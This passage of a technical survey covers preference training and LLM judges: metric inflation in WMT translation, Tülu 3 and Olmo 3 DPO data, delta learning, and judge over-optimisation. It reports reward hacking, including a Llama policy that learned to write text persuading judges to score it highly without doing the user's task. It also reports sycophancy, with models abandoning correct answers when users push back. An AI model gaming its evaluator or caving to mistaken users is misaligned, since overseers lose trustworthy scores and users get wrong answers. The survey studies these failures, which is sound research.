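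### Training on a metric or only selecting with it

A system can also use a metric to pick the best of N translations, without training on it. Wu and colleagues did this in 2026 with a prompted judge instead of a learned metric. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote eight successive drafts, and Gemini compared them in pairs, in both orders.

WMT's organisers expect automatic scores to be inflated for systems that used COMET or MetricX in training (*Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, 2024). They expect the same for systems that select outputs with quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

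Selection should change the output less than training does. If a system chooses among eight independent samples, no translation can become more than eight times as likely as before, because the model still has to produce it. This limits the KL divergence to log 8, or about 2.1, while OpenAI's larger summarisation policy reached 14. Training has no such limit, so it can make a kind of translation common even if the model hardly ever produced it before.

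The WMT25 results don't clearly separate the two. In2x, which used MBR but listed no preference tuning, ranked second for Japanese on automatic metrics, but people placed it between ninth and sixteenth. KIKIS listed neither preference tuning nor selection with a metric, yet it fell from an automatic rank of 3.2 to a human rank between thirteenth and sixteenth, so a drop in the human ranking doesn't prove that a system exploited a metric. Algharb used preference tuning, MBR and quality estimation, and people rated it best for Chinese, where its automatic rank was only 4.2.

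People rated both the plain Command A model and a version with preference tuning and MBR in eight language pairs. The tuned version had a better automatic rank in all eight and a higher human score in six, so the combination of tuning and MBR usually seems to have helped. From Czech to German, its human score was slightly lower, at 85.6 against 86.8. For Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6 even though the automatic rank improved from 8.6 to 4.1.

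### Checking one metric with another

An obvious remedy is to evaluate with a metric that was not used in training. WMT25 came close to this, since its automatic ranking included neither of the exact rewards used to train Shy-hunyuan-MT. But the ranking did include a smaller version of the same XCOMET metric, CometKiwi from the same family, and GEMBA judges that differed from the training judge mainly in the underlying model, so only MetricX came from a separate family.

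Even a metric from a separate family is a weak check if it was trained on the same ratings, just as polling several judges does not correct the mistakes they share. COMET and MetricX were trained on overlapping WMT ratings, so both probably miss errors that those raters tended to overlook. A policy that exploits this will score well on both metrics, and averaging the two scores will not expose it.

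*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) identifies one error that metrics are likely to share. WMT's standard procedure for testing metrics favours those that put accurate meaning ahead of natural phrasing, and metrics built to do well on the test acquire the same bias. A policy tuned on one such metric could produce stiff translations and still score well on another.

The metrics disagree widely about individual texts. For 56% of paragraphs at WMT25, the metrics' highest and lowest placements were at least 40% of the ranking apart. But this disagreement tends to average out over a whole test set, unlike an error that the metrics share.

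An unrelated metric may not match human judgement either. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked 11.5 on chrF++ for Bhojpuri, and people placed it last among the entries they rated. For Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++, but people placed it sixth, with a score of 4.8 out of 100.

Human rating of the finalists is the strongest remedy, but it is expensive. The ratings for English to Chinese alone took about 200 hours. To save money, the organisers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems for each language pair, with places reserved for the eight best small open ones. Human rating then exposes overrated systems, but an underrated one may never reach the raters. For Russian, Claude 4 had the fifth-highest human score but ranked only twelfth automatically among the systems that people rated, so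 a shortlist of ten would have excluded it.

Individual human ratings are also unreliable. *Hy-MT3* reports a test in which ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts revised these scores to build a gold standard, yet on average the annotators agreed with it on fewer pairs (54.7%) than a prompted judge did (59.9%). At WMT25, some raters of Serbian left non-existent words unmarked and penalised the Latin script inconsistently, so a translation researcher re-rated nine of the translations for 40 of the documents. Some lower rankings changed, but Gemini still ranked first, with Shy-hunyuan-MT, GPT-4.1 and the human translation close behind.

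## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: DPO in two open model families (2024–2026)

Most developers keep their preference data private, so outsiders can't tell what a judge contributed to the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Tülu and Olmo models. A judge labelled nearly all the preference pairs for Tülu 3 in 2024, but a year later the institute made many of the pairs for Olmo 3 without a judge.

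Both families put DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 30,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. Half were mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. The reward was 10 points for a correct response and zero for an incorrect one, with the usual penalty for drift subtracted in both cases.

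The training stages improve different skills. In the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters), DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4% to 49.8% but lowered the score on competition mathematics from 63.4% to 59.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised the mathematics score to 67.3% and left the AlpacaEval 2 win rate almost unchanged, at 51.4%.

### How Tülu 3 made a preference pair

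Lambert and colleagues adapted the method behind UltraFeedback. They combined prompts from SFT with prompts that SFT had not used, and added constraints to some of them. Four models from a larger pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated the responses on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the team paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, as Zephyr's developers had. In some pairs, Tülu's own SFT model wrote one of the two responses.

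About 20,000 preference pairs were made without a judge. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints. The answer to the rewritten prompt broke the original constraint, so it could serve as the rejected response to the original prompt. These pairs made the model better at following precise instructions. Preference sets aimed at mathematics and programming did not improve those skills.

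The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs in a single pass. It used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

The implicit reward averages the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it, which should help to counter DPO's tendency to lengthen responses. The team set β to 5, so the summed log-ratio is multiplied by 0.1 for a 50-token response and by 0.01 for a 500-token response.

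Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO after testing several methods on an early SFT model, which had an average benchmark score of 55.7. Length-normalised DPO reached 57.3 at its best and ordinary DPO reached 55.2, but they tried six settings for the former and only one for the latter. With the other settings unchanged, length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one pass over the data and 53.4 after three, which looks like the over-optimisation in the Pythia study.

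In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time. The team had not tuned PPO's reward model, so the comparison was a better test of how much machine time PPO needs than of how well it can score.

### Five judges, the same responses

To choose a judge, Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained one policy on each set of labels.

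| Judge | Average over 12 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The averages differ by at most 0.7 points across judges. Changing only the random seed during SFT had moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 0.3 points, so the gaps between judges are not much larger than noise. The team picked GPT-4o largely because it was cheap, fast and easy to use.

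This is reassuring for a developer who can't afford the best judge, but most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, so a judge's taste in prose would hardly affect the scores. It might affect AlpacaEval 2, where the labels from Llama 3.1 70B did worst and those from the larger Llama model did best. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2, yet using another GPT-4 model as the training judge gave no visible advantage there.

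The choice of responses had more effect. Pairs that included the SFT model's own outputs worked better than pairs written entirely by other models. Training on the final mixture also beat training on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's responses.

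Part of the gain probably came from having more prompts. Adding new prompts improved results, whereas making 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts worked no better than making one pair from each.

### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it is often unnecessary to collect stronger responses than those in UltraFeedback. They propose that a policy can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if it could already write something better than either.

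Suppose a policy typically scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy. In a preference pair, the chosen response scores 6 for accuracy and the rejected one scores 3, while both score 5 for rambling. Imitating the chosen response would make the policy less accurate and teach it to ramble. DPO instead pushes the policy away from the rejected response and towards the chosen one. Since the two ramble equally, this pushes the policy towards accuracy, and its score may rise above 8. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They show that the difference between two weak teachers can improve a student with high probability, even when each teacher alone would mislead it.

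They first tested the idea on UltraFeedback after removing all responses from models roughly as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while applying DPO to the original model with the same preference pairs raised the score to 64.5.

In another experiment, researchers counted bold headings. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 per response, on responses with only two or three.

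| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The experiment defines quality as the number of headings, so 81.1 counts as a success. It also shows the danger of the method, because the difference between the two responses doesn't limit how far training moves the policy in that direction. No response in the data had more than three headings, but the policy learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

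In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model. They kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. This required no judge, which saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

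They found that the chosen responses only had to be roughly as good as the policy's own. Beyond that point, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most. This conflicts with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which puts more weight on the quality of the chosen response.

### Olmo 3: judged and unjudged pairs together

The Allen Institute used delta learning for Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its Think variant writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its Instruct variant answers directly. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the team needed delta learning for Think partly because few open models published their reasoning, so it couldn't assemble a varied pool of responses for a judge to choose from. Instead, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected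 ones.

On ten benchmarks, an early 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 after SFT. More fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, so the policy was not learning from two weaker models. The developers think the extra fine-tuning lowered the score because the policy had already seen better examples during SFT.

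For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the team combined three kinds of pairs:

- 125,000 delta pairs, again from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, from a pool of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns, which differ only in the last response.

The first judged pairs trained a worse model than the pairs from the previous Olmo generation, even though the team had replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving little contrast within a pair. They then made sure that weaker models answered every prompt, and they always used the worst response as the rejected one instead of a random one. The revised pairs clearly beat the old data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* later found the same advantage in pairing good responses with much worse ones.

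Combining judged and delta pairs worked better than using either alone. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's scores changed throughout training.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
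| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |

DPO doubled the chat score, as one might expect, but it also greatly improved reasoning and mathematics, whereas it had not greatly improved mathematics in the largest Tülu 3 model. DPO also helped when combined with reinforcement learning. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three together 74.1. These figures come from single runs, so it is uncertain whether adding only DPO is better than adding only reinforcement learning.

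Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 delta pairs, while the score on a mathematics contest was still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treated the amount of preference data as a setting to tune.

They also had to control length, because both GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen model favoured longer text. For chat, they discarded pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but in informal tests the staff almost always preferred the shorter answers. Reinforcement learning starting from the length-controlled model also went more smoothly and reached better final scores.

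Olmo 3 uses a judge in its reinforcement learning stage, where Qwen3 32B scores chat responses that no program can check. The same model wrote many of the chosen responses for DPO. Li and colleagues' findings on preference leakage suggest that its scores may favour a policy trained on text it wrote.

### DPO in other recent open models

Preference training is less common in open models built mainly for reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that recent projects of this kind, including OpenThoughts and OpenCodeReasoning, skipped it. One exception they name is Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which also paired responses from models of different reasoning ability. Olmo 3 Think likewise uses DPO to improve reasoning before reinforcement learning.

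DPO and related methods remain in regular use for tasks without checkable answers, for example in Lumen and other recent translation systems. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for DPO's continued use: it costs less than training on fresh responses, works well where programs can't check the output, and gives reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone.

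### More agreement with mistaken users

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues reported a side effect of Olmo 3's preference data. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer. The 11 challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

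The researchers then repeated the DPO stage with each main type of pair separately. GPT-judged pairs raised the rate to 21.1%, and delta pairs raised it to 38.1%. When the researchers swapped the labels on the delta pairs, so that Qwen3 0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Neither type of pair explicitly trained the model to give way to users. Only 4% of the data came from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. Another language model checked every pair and found agreement with the user's stated views slightly more often in the rejected responses (6.4%) than in the chosen ones (5.9%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not solve the problem either.

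Blank and colleagues trace the effect to what a label means in delta learning. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given responses a and b to prompt x, the label records only which of them came from C. The probability that it was a is

σ( log [p_C(a|x) / p_R(a|x)] − log [p_C(b|x) / p_R(b|x)] ),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give each response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log [p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)] as the reward. Substituting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

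π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]^(1/β).

This formula has no term for the quality of a response. At β = 1, a response that C is three times as likely to write as R becomes three times as likely relative to the reference model, and at β = 0.5 it becomes nine times as likely. Olmo 3's length-normalised loss changes the exponent, but training still favours whatever is more typical of C than of R, including unwanted habits.

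If this is right, the increase should depend on how much more often C abandons correct answers than R does, not on C's rate alone. To test this, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on responses from 15 pairs of models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers each model abandoned when challenged.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Olmo 3's rate after DPO |
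|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

When OLMo 2 32B was the chosen model, Olmo 3 gave way slightly less often after DPO than before, even though OLMo 2 32B itself gave way twice as often as Qwen3 32B. Across all pairs, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in Olmo 3's final rate.

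That is strong evidence that the contrast matters. It is still unclear how differences between ordinary answers affect the policy's behaviour in arguments, which are rare in the data. Blank and colleagues propose that thousands of pairs each carry a faint trace of the habit. The results support this, since the rate rose steadily with the amount of delta data, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 33.0% with 100,000.

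The test may also make giving way look worse than it is. Every first answer was correct, so a model that had become more willing to reconsider could lose points but could not gain any by correcting real mistakes. A low rate of giving way is also not always a sign of good judgement. Qwen3 0.6B almost never changed its answer when a user simply objected, but gave way 59.1% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option. Olmo 3 gave way to such suggestions 97.5% of the time after SFT and almost as often after DPO (96.7%).

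Tülu 3's judged pairs had no such side effect. Its 8-billion-parameter model gave way 11.4% of the time after SFT and 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on the same prompts with delta pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using a judge to select among many models' responses, or pairing models that give way about equally often. Their experiments do not separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the larger pool of models.

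### The stronger model as a proxy

Delta learning does not use a judge, but it still relies on a proxy for quality, because it treats the stronger model's response as the better one. This causes random errors, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. It also causes systematic errors, because any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

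In October 2026, Curci and colleagues measured these clues. If the chosen model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model shows it in a share p_r, then a rule based only on that feature predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, gives the right label for 75% of pairs. More prompts do not help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models in the pool, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points become a less reliable clue.

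The clues in real data were strong. Qwen3 4B's responses were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in a judged dataset from many models. Controlling length would not remove all the clues. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, length gave almost no clue, but a small classifier given only formatting still ranked a chosen mathematics answer above a rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair of models it did so every time.

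The researchers then kept the prompts from the judged dataset, which the Allen Institute had made for OLMo 2 1B, and had a fixed pair of models write new responses. Training on the original judged data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the new responses lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over five model pairs. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, all did better with the judged data than with responses from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B.

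During training, the policies given fixed-model pairs ranked them correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the policies given judged pairs, but improved less on benchmarks. The policies given fixed-model pairs were probably learning to recognise which model had written a response.

These results are hard to reconcile with the delta-learning model that matched Tülu 3. The experiments used different starting models, prompts and response writers, and most of the policies that Curci and colleagues trained had already been post-trained by their developers. Delta pairs also seem sensitive to training settings. High learning rates often caused large drops in performance, so the researchers had to search lower rates than they used for the judged data.

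They also tested whether using a wider variety of models to write the responses would help without a judge. Nine models wrote the responses, and the researchers ranked the models by benchmark scores because size no longer predicted quality across different families. The table shows the average gain across seven benchmarks.

| Policy | Fixed pair of models, no judge | Nine models, no judge | Many models with a judge |
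|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.8 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.6 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Variety narrowed the gap for three of the four policies. The remaining gap suggests that a judge adds useful information by comparing the actual responses, although the judged dataset also used a different pool of models.

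## Training against a reasoning judge: the Meta and Yale study (2026)

Many newer judge models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which usually makes them more accurate on fixed tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University (2026) tested whether such a judge is also safer to train against. They trained their policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO.

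### How far GRPO results apply to DPO

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several responses to each prompt and the judge scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The strength of each adjustment is proportional to the response's distance from the average divided by the group's standard deviation.

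Training with GRPO against a judge is close to DPO with fresh judge labels, because both methods contrast the policy's better responses with its worse ones. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when each response either passes or fails, GRPO amounts to comparing each passing response with each failing one. Lanchantin and colleagues also got similar results from the two methods. Their GRPO model scored 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.1 on Arena-Hard, somewhat below their online DPO model.

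So if training with GRPO can exploit a weakness in a judge, training with online DPO probably can too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a direct example. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two shares did not grow when the labels came from the correct solutions, so the judge caused the growth, not DPO. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left no room for working. A model that wrote out its working got 84% right, and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

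In offline DPO, the policy can't generate a new kind of response during training and have the judge reward it. Some details of the GRPO experiment may not apply to online DPO either. The main Meta and Yale runs had no penalty for drift from the reference model, whereas the DPO loss always includes that model. Unlike GRPO, standard DPO also gives no extra weight to a response with an unusually high score.

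### The experiment

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from Tülu 3's preference data from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges. The setup follows the one Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimisation, but replaces their large reward model with a prompted language model.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Those without reasoning had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

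1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold-standard score, ŝ is the judge's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that is three points out therefore loses 0.11 of the reward. This second stage mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed output.

Liu and colleagues trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct) against these judges. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not trained on. During training, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

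### Judges that score without reasoning

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge over-optimised. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. With a larger judge, gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the largest judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size in school mathematics, where the correct answers are known, so no model has to act as the gold standard. The policy had half a billion parameters and trained with GRPO for 150 steps. Its reward was the judge's confidence that an answer was correct.

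| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Training against the largest judge did not lower accuracy, but this judge too accepted more of the policy's wrong answers as training went on, from 16% before training to 47% late in training. The judge may not be the reason accuracy stayed flat in the last row, because rewarding correct answers directly also produced no detectable gain in a policy this small.

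In the Meta and Yale study, a penalty for drift did not prevent over-optimisation. The researchers tried four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and all the policies declined in much the same way. They also had gpt-oss-120b write specific criteria for each prompt and gave these to the judge, both during its own training and when it was used to train policies. The judge's agreement with the gold standard improved, but the policies still over-optimised.

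### Judges that reason first

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold standard. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

The researchers then read 100 or more of the outputs. The Llama policy had learned to write text that persuaded judges it deserved a high score without doing what the user had asked, and it did so consistently. The gold-standard judge already had instructions to give a very low score to responses designed to win a high one. Several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

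Reasoning alone does not explain why these policies kept scoring well under the gold standard. The team trained two more reasoning judges with GRPO only, without teaching them to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and policies trained against those judges over-optimised in the usual way. Judges trained on shorter reasoning, averaging about 40 or 200 tokens instead of nearly 1,000, also generally produced policies that scored lower under the gold standard.

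A likely explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, learns its blind spots along with its good judgement. Outputs that such a judge wrongly scores highly then tend to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. When a judge has different blind spots, the policy exploits those, and gpt-oss-120b gives the outputs lower scores. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would also fit the results for their smallest reasoning judge, which presumably imitated less well. Policies trained against that judge did decline in gpt-oss-120b's scores, though less than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

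If this is right, over-optimisation was no less likely with the better reasoning judges, but the evaluator meant to detect it could no longer do so.

### The same comparison in online DPO

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in online DPO for story writing. The gold-standard judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict, without reasoning, which of two Reddit stories had more votes. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its labels and then chose between pairs of stories that the policy wrote during training.

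At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the non-reasoning judges did on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold standard. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The policies trained against reasoning judges also fell about twice as far from their peak rating by the end of the run.

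That is the opposite of the Meta and Yale ranking, but in both studies the judges that produced the highest-scoring policies worked in the same way as the gold standard. In the Meta and Yale study, the gold standard reasoned first and the successful judges had copied its reasoning, while in the story study both answered directly. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared between the judges and the gold standard could account for part of the advantage. They had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, and the non-reasoning side won 42, which is too close to an even split to settle the matter.

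High ratings also did not reflect repetition that any reader of several stories would notice. In one setting, when the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached its highest gold-standard rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts.

These policies trained for only about 460 steps, so it is unclear whether online DPO would produce the behaviour seen in the Llama policy with longer training.

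### Why agreement on a fixed test gave no warning

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with the gold standard. An alpha of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Large differences between scores reduce alpha more than small ones.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
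|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold standard | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold standard | 89.3 | High |

The judges with agreement scores of 87.8 and 89.3 had very different effects, but a cut-off between those scores would not have worked, because the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that scored poorly under the gold standard, while one of those with the lowest agreement produced policies that scored well. None of the five agreement scores could be used to predict that policies would score well by fooling the gold standard.

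The test could not have shown this, because its 738 examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data. None were written by a policy that had been trained for hundreds of steps to raise the judge's score. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a very high score to one kind of response, which makes up one in 100,000 ordinary responses. A test of 738 responses has less than a 1% chance of including one, so the judge's weakness would not affect its agreement score. But training can lead the policy to produce that kind of response routinely.

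A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has bullet points. This verdict counts as correct on a fixed test, but a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to add bullet points.

The researchers compared two reasoning judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning against the first judge steadily improved a policy, but with the second, the reward kept rising while the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. On one of the benchmarks, the first judge gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59%. Two judges are too few to establish what caused the difference in training results, and the reference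 reasons came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Accuracy and usefulness are also weakly linked in reward models other than reasoning judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes eight reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other experiments in which more accurate reward models did not lead to better policies. In the story-writing study, a reasoning judge that agreed with the gold standard 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time.

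A judge's agreement with human labels can fail to carry over even to more data of the same kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

A fixed test is still useful for ruling out poor judges. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter judge had an agreement score of only 41.7. But once several judges score in the high eighties, the test is little help in telling which one is safe to train against.

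### What this means for benchmarks scored by models

The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard, although the benchmark uses a different judge (GPT-4.1), compares two responses instead of scoring one, and has different prompts from those used in training. On the creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of o3, a leading OpenAI reasoning model of 2025. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%. On the part with harder technical questions, the policy scored 39.1%.

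The researchers also trained the same Llama model against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. This model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8%. It too had learned to win over judges. For the harder questions, Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, but this evidently did not stop the model from winning it over.

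A similar precaution worked in Zhou's mathematics experiment. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when its prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. In mathematics, a judge can reject any answer that differs from its own, but an open-ended request has many good answers, so a difference doesn't show that a response is bad.

Using a judge from another model family does not guarantee that wrong answers will be rejected either. After the self-training in Zhou's experiment, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required unanimous approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55%.

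Much of the evidence for training with judges comes from benchmarks of this kind. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* evaluates its judge-trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and Lanchantin and colleagues relied on the same two benchmarks to check that their policies had not merely exploited the reward model. The reported gains may well be real, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

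Tests that a program can mark are a partial safeguard, because they can show losses that a judge's score does not. In one of Lanchantin's runs, online DPO on ordinary chat requests raised the Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 47.4% to 35.0%.

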